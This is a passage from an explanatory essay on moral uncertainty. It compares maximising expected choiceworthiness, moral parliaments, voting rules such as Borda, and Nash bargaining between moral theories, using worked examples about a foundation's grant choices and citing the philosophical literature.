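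Accepting fanaticism would also change people's priorities. Baker expects that it would lead philosophers to search comparative religion and mysticism for theories with ever larger infinities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and who are right. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably spend nearly all their resources looking for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

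For now, reckless people might act much like everyone else, because a flourishing civilisation is also the most likely to find infinite value, if any exists. Their reasons would still be strange. Their main reason to avoid smoking, for example, might be to live long enough for someone to discover a source of infinite value.

### Bounding value

If no theory could score an option above 100 or below −100, the digital-minds theory would have little effect on the ranking at a credence of 0.001. But total utilitarianism has no such limit, since one more happy life adds as much value to a crowded universe as to an empty one. Baker points out that a version with a limit is a different theory, and that the original still deserves some credence.

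The staff could instead leave the theories unchanged and put a limit in their own decision rule. Baker considers turning each score x into a utility of 100 · tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small scores and levels off at 100 and −100. Reflection then averages 13.8, wider concern 10.8 and the doctrine 10.0. The digital-minds theory contributes at most 0.1 to any of these averages. But the rule also cuts the total utilitarian score for the doctrine from 100 to 76, so the doctrine doesn't regain the lead it had in the original table.

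A limit can also hide real differences in stakes. In another of Baker's cases, one option is better by 100,000 points on a theory with credence 0.49, and the other is better by 10,000 points on a theory with credence 0.51. The limit shrinks both gaps to about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake on the first theory.

Baker adds that a person who is unsure about morality should also be unsure whether to use a limit. If she weighs the decision rules by their stakes, plain MEC will win, because its stakes have no limit. She could reply that people ought to follow the correct decision rule whether or not they know which one it is. But then she would have to explain why the same isn't true of the correct moral theory.

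Bounded value has odd consequences even without moral uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas note that if remote galaxies had long ago held enough happy lives to bring the universe near the upper limit of value, greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty would add almost no value. Lower limits are especially hard to defend. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that in a world already near a lower limit, it could be right to add a vast amount of suffering for a small benefit. But if only gains were limited, disasters could still dominate the ranking.

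### Rescaling the theories

Giving every theory the same range or variance stops the digital-minds theory from deciding the ranking. Under either rule, it adds less than 0.002 to any option's rescaled average, and reflection remains far ahead. The drawback is that these results would be the same even if the theory's scores were a trillion times larger.

Baker imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's demanding ethics and Dudeism, a religion that teaches people to take it easy and is modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*. Lives depend on her choices if Singer is right, but very little depends on them if Dudeism is right. After rescaling, the two have equal influence over whether she gives to charity or goes bowling. Even if she equalised the variance across all the choices she might face, Dudeism would still have as much influence as Singer's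 ethics over her life as a whole.

### Ignoring tiny credences

The staff could disregard any theory with a credence below, say, 0.002. If a new argument then raised their credence in the digital-minds theory from 0.0019 to 0.0021, wider concern's average would jump from 11 to 116. The result would also depend on how finely they divide theories, as it does under My Favourite Theory. They would count a theory with a credence of 0.003 but disregard it if they split it into three versions with a credence of 0.001 each.

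Beckstead and Thomas find the same flaw in rules that ignore improbable outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years could turn out in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so someone who ignored every improbable outcome would see no value in it. They describe a better rule, which ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, except to break ties. But this rule also has a sharp threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives would be no better than a chance just above it of creating one.

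Setting the credence to exactly zero would be worse. MacAskill and colleagues point out that no evidence could then raise it, even if all of a person's intellectual peers came to accept the theory after long reflection.

A more promising idea is to exclude theories that people know to be false, just as they can ignore a mugger who promises astronomical rewards for their wallet. Baker doubts that anyone knows absolutism to be false, or longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should often govern present decisions. Amplified theories are even harder to exclude because they differ from the originals only in the size of the stakes.

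Suppose the staff give a credence of 0.001 to a version of the human-centred theory on which everything matters 100,000 times as much. Reflection then gains 600 points and wider concern loses 200, which easily outweighs the 50 points from the digital-minds theory. Any theory that isn't indifferent between the options could decide the ranking if its stakes were made large enough.

### Leaving MEC

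Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements for MEC, one of which is a trimmed mean. For each option, the analyst drops the theories with the highest and lowest scores, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the rest. They prove that theories with a total credence of k or less can't take over in the sense they define, but that larger groups can. When k is 0.01, the digital-minds theory drops out of every row and the doctrine returns to first place with 16 points.

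A larger k can exclude theories that the staff take seriously. With k at 0.25, the suffering-focused theory drops out of the doctrine's row and the doctrine's average rises to 28, even though that theory's score of −60 is the main objection to the doctrine.

Their other replacement ranks options by median score, the score with no more than half of the credence on either side of it. They prove that it isn't fanatical at any credence below one half. But a theory with more than half the credence always decides the ranking, however much is at stake according to the others. In the foundation's table, the human-centred theory now has a credence of 0.4995, and the medians are 20 for wider concern, 10 for reflection and −4 for the doctrine. If its credence rose to 0.501, each median would be the human-centred score, and reflection would win with 6 to wider concern's −2. So a shift in credence of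 0.0015 can still reverse the ranking, though the deciding theory would be more likely than not. Szabo and colleagues favour a compromise with moderate trimming.

My Favourite Theory isn't fanatical either, and the foundation would still fund reflection under it. But it still faces Gustafsson's objection that following it can be worse in expectation on every theory a person takes seriously. Makins's proposal to use the strength of a person's desires helps only if that person cares less than proportionately about enormous stakes.

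Baker thinks fanaticism counts heavily in favour of MEC's rivals, including the moral parliament. In a parliament of a thousand delegates, the digital-minds theory would have one delegate, with one vote however much was at stake.

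## Moral parliaments that vote

Nick Bostrom suggested this kind of parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. He described it publicly in 2009, in a short blog post that left most of the rules unspecified. Readers of the forum LessWrong later tried to work out the rules in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, and Newberry and Ord published the first formal account in 2021.

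Each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence. With 100 seats, the foundation's parliament would have 30 total utilitarians, 20 suffering-focused delegates and 50 human-centred ones. Credences that include fractions of a percent need a larger chamber. Splitting a theory into two versions doesn't change the vote if both favour the same option, because together they have as many seats as before.

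The delegates know one another's preferences and how many delegates each theory has. Before voting, they can propose new options, unite behind a compromise, or trade votes on different motions. Bostrom's example is a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Her parliament would mostly vote for a selfish life, but the utilitarian delegates could concede most issues in return for some donations to research on preventing human extinction. Bostrom ruled out blackmail between delegates without fully defining it, and he left open who sets the agenda.

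### A lottery that never takes place

If delegates knew that the option with the most votes wins, those representing a theory with more than half the seats could ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore recommend proportional chances voting, in which each delegate casts one vote and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If the foundation's delegates made no deals, reflection would have a 50% chance of winning, the doctrine 30% and wider concern 20%. Under this rule, even delegates in a large majority have a reason to negotiate, since a few opposing votes could produce an outcome they hate.

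The delegates bargain and vote in the belief that the lottery will take place, but it never does, and the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but because the delegates are imaginary, we can assume that they don't.

With the foundation's original options, the pretence changes nothing. No trade would help both sides, so reflection wins with 50 votes. The result changes if the delegates can also vote for the debating programme described earlier, which scores 40, 25 and 5. In one possible deal, all the human-centred and suffering-focused delegates switch to the programme, along with 10 of the 30 total utilitarians. This deal raises the lottery's expected score under each theory.

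| Theory | Expected score without a deal | Expected score with the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarian | 49 | 52 |
| Suffering-focused | −7 | 8 |
| Human-centred | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The programme gets 80 votes and the foundation funds it. But the total utilitarians agreed only because they believed the doctrine still had a 20% chance. The programme is worth 40 to them, which is less than the 49 they expected without a deal but more than the 30 they would have got from reflection. The imaginary lottery protects minorities by making compromises more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them what they bargained for.

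Holding a real lottery would keep that promise but risk a terrible result. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine an AI system with 0.1% credence in a theory that opposes all technology and favours shutting down the internet forever. If the system drew lots at every step, with a 0.1% chance of a shutdown each time, the chance of a shutdown within a thousand steps would be about 63%. Drawing once, before deployment, would reduce the risk, but other teams would make their own draws, and every change in the credences would call for a new one. The foundation would draw only once, but with a 30% chance of a lasting change that the staff think is probably harmful.

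Newberry and Ord also argue that delegates in a parliament can reach compromises that MEC would not select. Suppose option A scores 100 on one theory and 0 on another, B scores the reverse, and C scores 60 on both. If the first theory has a credence of 0.7 and points count equally, A's average is 70 and C's is 60, so MEC selects A. In the parliament, a delegate for A and a delegate for B can agree to both switch to C. This raises the total value of their two votes from 100 points to 120 on each theory. Thirty pairs can make this swap, so C wins by 60 votes to 40.

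They suggest that some parliaments could choose a version of C that scores 45 on both theories, though it would not rank first under any weighted average. That seems doubtful for the kind of parliament they recommend, because a swap would now turn 100 points into 90, and delegates who maximise expected value would refuse it. To choose C, the delegates would have to be averse to risk or bargain by some other rule.

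### Ballots for theories that only rank

These deals rely on scores, because a delegate has to know whether a compromise is worth giving up a chance of something better. But some theories only rank the options. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) proposes using a voting rule to combine such theories, without bargaining.

He tests rules on the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent, while a crowd outside threatens to riot unless she convicts him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has credence 0.35 in a utilitarian theory, which ranks the options in that order. Common-sense morality, at 0.34, ranks a retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction. A theory of duties, at 0.31, ranks acquittal first, then a retrial, then conviction. Under both My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option, she should convict, although she is certain that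 a retrial is at least second best and 65% sure that convicting is the worst option.

Under the Borda rule, an option gets one point from a theory for each option that the theory ranks below it, and the analyst weights the points by credence. A retrial gets 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70. The fifth column below shows the same calculation for the foundation. The last column includes a second campaign for the doctrine, which every theory ranks just below the first.

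| Intervention | Total utilitarian (0.3) | Suffering-focused (0.2) | Human-centred (0.5) | Borda score | With a copy of the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Wider concern | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| No intervention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| One doctrine | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Copy of the doctrine | | | | | 0.9 |

The doctrine came first under MEC because it scored 100 points on the total utilitarian view. In the vote it comes last, and would still come last if that score were 31 or a million, because only its rank on that view counts.

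Approval voting, in which each theory can approve any number of options, also selects reflection. If theories approve every option they rank above doing nothing, reflection gets approval from all three, wider concern from theories with a combined credence of 0.5, and the doctrine from 0.3. But other cutoffs are possible, and a ranking alone doesn't determine which one to use.

In ranked-choice voting, the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to the next choice on each ballot. Wider concern drops out here, and its votes go to reflection, which beats the doctrine by 0.7 to 0.3. But extra support can make an option lose. Suppose theories with credences of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26 rank options A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. C drops out and A wins. If 0.10 of credence then moves from the second theory to the first, which ranks A highest, B drops out instead,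 its votes go to C, and C beats A by 0.51 to 0.49.

Many voting theorists prefer rules that always elect an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, as reflection would here. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because of how they respond to changes in credence. In their example, a commander named Jane must take aid through enemy territory. One common rule of this kind chooses the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and at first it selects arming her soldiers heavily. She then hears new arguments for a theory that strictly forbids killing civilians and engineers to help her mission, and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4. The rule now selects bombing an ammunition factory and killing ten engineers, which that theory ranks below arming the soldiers. This can't happen under the Borda rule, because more credence in a theory that agrees with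 its ranking of two options never reverses that ranking.

If one theory ranks three options A, B, C and an equally likely theory ranks them C, B, A, the Borda rule produces a three-way tie, though B looks like the natural compromise. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B would be a form of risk aversion, which they don't build into MEC either.

### Copies and the agenda

In the table's last column, adding a copy of the doctrine that nobody would fund lifts the doctrine from last place to a tie with doing nothing. The doctrine gains a point from every theory, while the other options gain a point only from theories that rank them above the doctrine. With six such copies, each slightly worse than the last, the doctrine would beat reflection by 6.9 to 6.7. Here too a staff member could rig the result, this time by adding six inferior copies of her favourite proposal.

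MacAskill discusses a version of this problem in which a woman can divert a runaway trolley by pushing a switch to the left or to the right. It would be bizarre if her decision depended on whether that counts as one option or two. He gives each option a size and divides that size when the option is divided. An option's score is then the total size of the options ranked below it minus the total size of those ranked above it. With this change, the foundation's original scores are 2.0 for reflection, −0.2 for wider concern, −0.6 for no intervention and −1.2 for the doctrine, so the order is the same as before.

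If the doctrine and its copy count as half an option each, the doctrine rises to −0.7 and stays last of the original four. With two inferior copies, and each of the three counted as a third of an option, it rises to −0.53 and passes no intervention. But it can never rise above −0.2, however many copies there are, so it can't overtake reflection. The repair works perfectly for exact duplicates and limits the distortion from near ones. It requires someone to judge how large each option is, and MacAskill relies on an intuitive sense of size.

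Removing an option can change the result too. A manager is choosing between three job applicants and has credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in three theories that rank them ABC, BCA and CAB. The Borda scores are 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.1 for C, so the manager should hire C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, although nothing about B or C has changed.

No voting rule avoids every problem of this sort. According to a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule that handles every possible set of rankings can respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one theory from always deciding the outcome, and keep the same winner whenever a losing option drops out. MacAskill gives up the last condition. He argues that while A is available, the majority preference for B over C is no special objection to C, since a similar majority prefers A to B. Once A is gone, that reply to the objection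 no longer works. This may justify Jason's change of mind, but whoever decides which proposals the foundation considers still has some control over the outcome.

### Theories of different kinds, and theories with gaps

A real moral parliament will include different kinds of theory. Tarsney points out in *Vive la Différence?* that the variety goes well beyond theories that score options and theories that rank them. An extreme libertarian theory might only divide options into permissible and forbidden, while common-sense morality might give exact ratios for some choices and rough comparisons for others. A rule suited to one kind of theory may ignore much of the information another provides, or not work on it at all.

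He tentatively defends combining the theories in stages as the least bad approach. An analyst might first average the theories whose scores are comparable, then hold a vote between the result and the theories that only rank options. MacAskill and colleagues describe a case where this goes wrong. A theory with credence 4/9 only ranks three options, in the order ABC. Two other theories share a scale, and they score A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0 (credence 2/9) and at 0, 10 and 20 (credence 3/9). Averaging these two gives the order CBA with a weight of 5/9, so C wins the vote. But if the person loses all her credence in the theory that scores A at 20, and rescales the rest, A wins, even though losing credence in a theory that favours A should not help A.

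They prefer to do everything in one step, using Borda scores in place of the numbers that a purely ordinal theory lacks. If the foundation's human-centred theory only ranks the options, its Borda scores are 3 for reflection, 2 for no intervention, 1 for wider concern and 0 for the doctrine. Equalising the variance of all three theories then gives averages of 1.64 for reflection, 0.89 for no intervention, 0.79 for wider concern and 0.44 for the doctrine. Wider concern falls behind no intervention because its small harm to people, originally −2, counts as a full step down in the ranking.

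A different problem arises when a theory leaves two options incomparable. The weighted average is then missing a term, so MEC can't compare them either. Even a very small credence in nihilism, on which nothing is better than anything else, would be enough to cause this. MacAskill calls the problem infectious incomparability.

The philosopher Jacob Ross suggests disregarding theories that don't compare the policies in question. On his view, if some theories rank A above B and none ranks B above A, we should choose A. MacAskill replies with three theories that each compare only one pair of policies. One ranks A above B, another B above C, and the last C above A, so Ross's principle gives a circular ranking.

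Another idea is to fill the gaps in every possible way and accept only the conclusions that hold however they are filled. MacAskill imagines Terry, who can save a billion people and has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in nihilism. One way to fill nihilism's gap is to say that letting the people die is worth a trillion lives. Even at 1% credence, that outweighs the billion, so the method doesn't imply that Terry should save them.

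MacAskill proposes settling each theory's gaps before combining the theories. Nihilism permits both options, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and Terry should save the billion. However, a person's choices can still form a cycle from one decision to the next.

This treatment can favour an option that a theory can't compare with the others. Suppose the foundation's human-centred theory values both welfare and liberty but has no way to weigh them. It ranks reflection first, no intervention second and the doctrine third, but can't compare wider concern with any of them. It then permits both reflection and wider concern, because it ranks nothing above either. If the staff treat the permitted options as tied for first and the rest as tied for last, reflection scores 1.5 and wider concern 1.3, compared with 2.0 and −0.2 before. Wider concern now scores almost as high as reflection, although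 the theory doesn't rank it above any other option.

### Early experiments with voting machines

In 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman tested two voting methods on simple AI agents that used reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley is heading for several people, and the agent can divert it toward one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while a rival theory of duties counts only harm that the agent causes.

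In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions, and learns to spend it to its own best advantage. The agent weights the votes by its credence in each theory. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, not to Nash bargaining, which involves cooperation. In variance voting, tactical voting is impossible because each theory's votes are its actual scores, rescaled to have the same variance as every other theory's.

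When there was only one decision, the Nash voters spent their whole budget on their favourite action, so the theory with more credence always won, whether two people or ten were on the track. When a second trolley problem followed, with an unknown number of people at risk, the voters saved some of their budget if the stakes in the first were low. Ecoffet and Lehman also added a middle option. It harmed two people, usually fewer than doing nothing would, and was less objectionable under the theory of duties than pushing a man onto the track. This option almost never won under Nash voting, but it did under variance voting when the credences were similar.

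Adding a "doomsday" action reversed the result. The action scored badly under both theories, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for the theory of duties. Nash voting made the same choices as before, but variance voting often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

Adding a fifth proposal changed the foundation's variance scores for the same reason. Suppose there are five people on the track, and the analyst equalises the variance over this decision alone. Diverting the trolley is 4 points better on utilitarianism and 1 point worse on the theory of duties. With only two options, utilitarianism wins if it has more than half the credence. Adding doomsday to the list raises the standard deviations to 140 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for the theory of duties. The rescaled gaps are then 0.03 and 0.22, so utilitarianism must have about 89% of the credence to win.

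Ecoffet and Lehman also found that when budgets are proportional to credence, splitting a theory into versions can give it more votes. Suppose a theory can cast votes equal to the square root of its budget. Utilitarianism, with credence 0.6, can then cast 0.77 votes, against 0.63 for a theory of duties with credence 0.4. If the theory of duties is split into two versions with credence 0.2 each, they can cast 0.89 votes between them and win. Giving every theory the same budget and weighting the votes by credence afterwards avoids this.

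The agents were tiny, and each result came from a single training run, but the doomsday effect follows from the arithmetic, so it would also affect a larger system. Rethink Priorities has since built a tool that lets people without programming skills try several voting rules on their own credences.

### Stakes and sequences

A one-off vote can ignore enormous differences in stakes, as Nash voting did. A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes a single choice in which one theory considers A vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory considers A a tiny bit better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so A wins. The commenter adds that we can't assume there will be future votes to trade on, because the choice might come on someone's deathbed.

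Another participant suggests that delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, and agree on a policy for all of them. This resembles the experiment with two trolleys, where uncertainty about future stakes made the theories save their votes, but it requires an estimate of which decisions are likely. Someone else proposes adding dummy bills that the delegates believe are real. Delegates whose theory has little at stake in the actual vote could then trade their votes on it for concessions that never happen. But someone has to invent the dummy bills, and that person would control the bargaining.

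Separate votes can also add up to a result that is bad according to every theory. Suppose the foundation has three equally probable theories and votes on a different small campaign each year. Each campaign is worth 1 point on two theories and −5 on the third, and the theory that gets −5 is different each time. Every campaign passes by two to one, but after three years the result is 3 points worse on each theory than if all three had failed. This doesn't depend on any exchange rate between theories, because the total is negative on each theory's own scale. Delegates who considered all three campaigns together would reject them.

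Newberry and Ord recognise this weakness, and also that a parliament's choices can form a cycle, like Ursula's. They think some such flaw is almost unavoidable in a method that avoids fanaticism. Bundling decisions reduces both problems, and a single vote on every choice in a person's life would remove them, but nobody could work out what the delegates would decide. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options. A foundation could go somewhat further and put several years of grants to one vote, so that each theory's delegates could give way on the campaigns that matter least to them.

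## Bargaining between theories

Delegates in a moral parliament can make deals before they vote. Bargaining methods replace the vote with a negotiated agreement. Each theory has an imaginary negotiator who wants whatever that theory recommends, and the person deciding does what the negotiators would agree on. John Nash's 1950 account of such agreements is standard in economics. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) adapt it to moral theories in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

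Their rule needs a disagreement point, or default, which is what each theory gets if the negotiators can't agree. If dᵢ is the default's score on theory Tᵢ, the rule is to choose the option A with the largest value of

N(A) = Π (CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^P(Tᵢ)

The formula raises each theory's gain over the default to the power of the credence in that theory, then multiplies the results. An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as the default on every theory.

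Suppose the foundation's default is no intervention, which scores 0 on all three theories. The doctrine scores below 0 on two theories and wider concern scores below 0 on one, so only reflection qualifies. Its product is 30^0.3 × 10^0.2 × 6^0.5, or about 10.8.

Assume from here on that the foundation can also split its budget in any proportions and that returns are constant, so half the budget buys half the score. Some mixtures now qualify, but none does better than reflection alone. Moving 1% of the budget from reflection to the doctrine would raise the total utilitarian gain by 2.3%, lower the suffering-focused gain by 7% and lower the human-centred gain by 1.7%, a loss of about 1.5% when weighted by credence. Moving 1% to wider concern instead would lose about 0.4%, and larger moves would lose more.

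### Why the rule needs no common unit

Under MEC, the staff had to decide how many utilitarian points a human-centred point was worth, and the doctrine lost its lead once that number passed 1.4. The Nash rule gives the same ranking whatever the number is. Multiplying every human-centred score by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10^0.5, or about 3.2, so the order doesn't change. Adding 50 to every human-centred score also raises the default by 50, so the gains stay the same. Splitting a theory into two equal parts doesn't change the order either, because x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5.

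*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) contrasts this product with the utilitarian approach of adding up everyone's utilities. In an example from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant's *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), one agreement gives each of two bargainers a gain of 4, and another gives them gains of 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both cases, but their products are 16 and 12, so the Nash rule favours the equal division.

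Nash showed that for bargainers of equal power, only this rule meets four conditions: (1) rescaling one party's scores doesn't change the outcome; (2) no available alternative is better for one party and worse for none; (3) parties in identical positions get identical results; and (4) removing an option the parties would not have chosen doesn't change their choice. The version with credences drops the third condition, since a theory with more credence should have more bargaining power.

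### Choosing the default

When a union and an employer fail to agree, there is a real outcome, such as a strike. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates for the default outcome, and the choice among them matters a great deal to the foundation. The candidates include doing nothing, giving each theory the worst score available to it, and the "random dictator", a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding alone equals the credence in it.

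| Default | Default's scores (total utilitarian, suffering-focused, human-centred) | Agreed budget |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0, 0, 0 | All to reflection |
| Each theory's worst score among all four options | 0, −60, −4 | All to reflection |
| Each theory's worst score, leaving out no intervention | 20, −60, −4 | 80% reflection, 20% doctrine |
| Random dictator | 49, −7, 1.4 | 50% reflection, 30% doctrine, 20% wider concern |

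The two middle rows differ only in whether doing nothing counts as an option. That shouldn't affect the result, because reflection is better than doing nothing on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Abdullah, a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter. He is choosing between cash transfers, vegan leaflets and disease control when he receives a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Cash transfers are better than the migraine research on both of his theories, so the fourth application shouldn't affect his choice among the first three.

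They suggest finding the worst scores only among options that no alternative beats on every theory, which gives the third row of the table. The same fix works for MEC with equal range or variance. The proposal to put animals' interests ahead of people's, which distorted the foundation's rescaled scores, would be excluded because reflection is better on all three theories.

A member of the Rethink Priorities team that built the moral parliament tool reported a similar problem in a comment on John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025). The team had included Nash bargaining in the tool, and the commenter came to think that the bargaining results depend heavily on the default. In the commenter's example, one worldview counts suffering everywhere and the other counts only what happens nearby.

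| | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
| Option B | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

B wins if the default is the status quo, and A wins if it is the worst possible outcome. On the first worldview, B is 2 points better than A either way, but those 2 points double the gain over the status quo and add only 0.02% to the gain over the worst outcome. The worldview on which the worst outcome is most terrible therefore loses almost all its influence when that outcome is the default.

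The commenter adds that anyone content with the default has disproportionate bargaining power. For instance, if the default were no future, it would be hard to reach any bargain with antinatalists, who think it is wrong to create people.

### Compromise and coin tosses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove a simple result for two theories that disagree about two options. If the default gives each theory its worst score, the Nash solution is exactly the random dictator's lottery. To see why, let λ be the probability of the first theory's favourite. The first theory then gets a fraction λ of its largest possible gain, and the second gets 1 − λ. With credence p in the first theory, the product is proportional to

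λ^p · (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

This is largest when λ = p. If the person can divide money between the options and returns are constant, the same calculation applies to the shares. A donor with 70% credence in a theory that favours a poverty charity and 30% in one that favours an animal charity would give 70% of her money to the first charity and 30% to the second. Under MEC she would give everything to one charity, unless the two tied.

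Many donors feel drawn to splitting their gifts, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this does not count in favour of bargaining. Under the Nash rule, tossing a weighted coin to decide which charity gets all the money is just as good as dividing it, because the expected scores are the same. Few people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss. Returns may actually diminish, in which case MEC can recommend splitting too, or the inclination to split may be a mistake.

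The trouble arises because maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm grows more and more slowly, so the rule avoids options that are bad in expectation under a particular theory. But it doesn't penalise a gamble that is good in expectation under every theory, even if the gamble could end in a result that is terrible under all of them.

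With more options, the rule tends to pick compromises. If three options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) on two theories, the rule picks the middle one whenever the credence in each theory is between 0.3 and 0.7.

### One decision or all of them

Bargaining over several decisions together can give a different result from bargaining over each one separately. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Each pair of choices has a score under each theory, with the utilitarian score first.

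| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, each is a disagreement between two equally likely theories, so the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and her expected score is 0 on both theories. If the theories bargain over both choices at once, each gives way on the choice that matters less to it. She then lets the two die, funds work on extinction risk, and scores 9 on both theories.

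Under MEC, a decision-maker gets the same answer whether she considers separable issues together or apart. Under bargaining, the answer can depend on which issues she considers together, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds. Ideally the theories would bargain over a person's whole life, but nobody can work out such a bargain, and any narrower set of choices seems arbitrary.

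Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a non-arbitrary boundary. A person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily settle both of her choices together, so she should, but she can't choose a complete plan for the rest of her life. By this test, a foundation that can plan five years of grants at once should bargain over all five. The test is sensible, but it implies that two funders with the same credences and opportunities should act differently if one can plan further ahead.

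### The contest with MEC

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which the theories' scores are adjusted to have the same spread. Neither method needs a prior exchange rate, and both can ignore options that are worse on every theory. The draft counted against bargaining its indifference between splitting and tossing a coin, and the problem of small worlds. The published article, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), is more favourable to bargaining and calls it an open question which approach is better.

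The draft names fanaticism as the most plausible reason to resist its conclusion. With a credence of 0.001, the digital-minds theory determined the foundation's ranking under MEC. Under the Nash rule, with no intervention as the default, the whole budget still goes to reflection. Multiplying the digital-minds theory's scores by a trillion wouldn't change that allocation. If the credence rose to 0.01, less than 1% of the budget would move to wider concern.

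The rule is not completely safe from improbable theories, though. Suppose theory T₁ favours option A, theory T₂ favours option B, and the person can choose either one or any lottery between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash solution is B for certain if

P(T₂) / P(T₁) > [(CW₁(A) − CW₁(B)) / (CW₁(B) − d₁)] × [(CW₂(B) − d₂) / (CW₂(B) − CW₂(A))]

Suppose that on T₁, A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1,000 points better than the default. On T₂, B is 10 points better than A and 11 points better than the default. The right-hand side is then 1/1,000 × 11/10, or 0.0011, so a credence of about 0.11% in T₂ is enough for B to be chosen. The negotiator for T₁ concedes everything because it has so much to lose if bargaining breaks down. Whether this could happen in practice depends on the default, and nobody has found a uniquely convincing one.

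### A marketplace of theories

One way to choose the default is to give each theory property rights over a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's credence in it. Each theory's representative can spend its share however it likes or make contracts with the others. If they don't reach an agreement, each spends its own share.

Plant (2022) sketches this idea informally as internal bargaining in *Wheeling and dealing*. Lloyd develops it into an economic model in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*. Kaczmarek and colleagues call the approach Moral Marketplace Theory. It uses Nash's original formula, without credences as exponents, because the shares already reflect the credences.

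The approach began as a defence of proportional giving. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine Jane, who has 60% credence in a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and 40% in one that favours local soup kitchens. On each theory, a dollar does five times as much good at the preferred charity. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the credence-weighted average is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

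The average rises with d, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. In the marketplace the representatives have nothing to trade, and the money is split 60 to 40.

Kaczmarek and colleagues think many people would find the split more attractive, and point out that some large donors already work this way. Open Philanthropy, for example, divides its money among several "worldviews". They also question the analogy between moral uncertainty and gambling. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but there may be no such common measure across moral theories. They therefore look for a fair compromise between the theories instead of a good bet.

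The wish to split could also be a bias. Lloyd mentions investors who put four-fifths of their savings into bonds when a provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, and four-fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed, which looks irrational. He replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty holds up much better on reflection, but this is weak support for a general rule because other people's intuitions may not hold up as well.

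He has a better argument for the marketplace's default over the random dictator. Suppose the theory with 60% credence is risk-averse and values a share h of the money at √h, while the other theory values its share in direct proportion. To the cautious theory, a 60% chance of all the money is worth the same as 36% of it for certain. Its representative will therefore accept a poor deal to avoid the lottery, and the Nash solution gives it only half the money. It is hard to see why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its preferred charity's funding by a sixth. If each theory owns its share outright, the cautious theory keeps its 60%.

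Lloyd also wants to include theories that don't follow expected utility theory. The Nash formula can't be applied to these, so he replaces it with a rule that uses only each representative's ranking of the acceptable agreements. In one of his examples, three representatives rank three agreements, from best to worst, as XYZ, ZYX and YXZ. Y is the best compromise because it is the only agreement that nobody ranks last.

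### Trades over time

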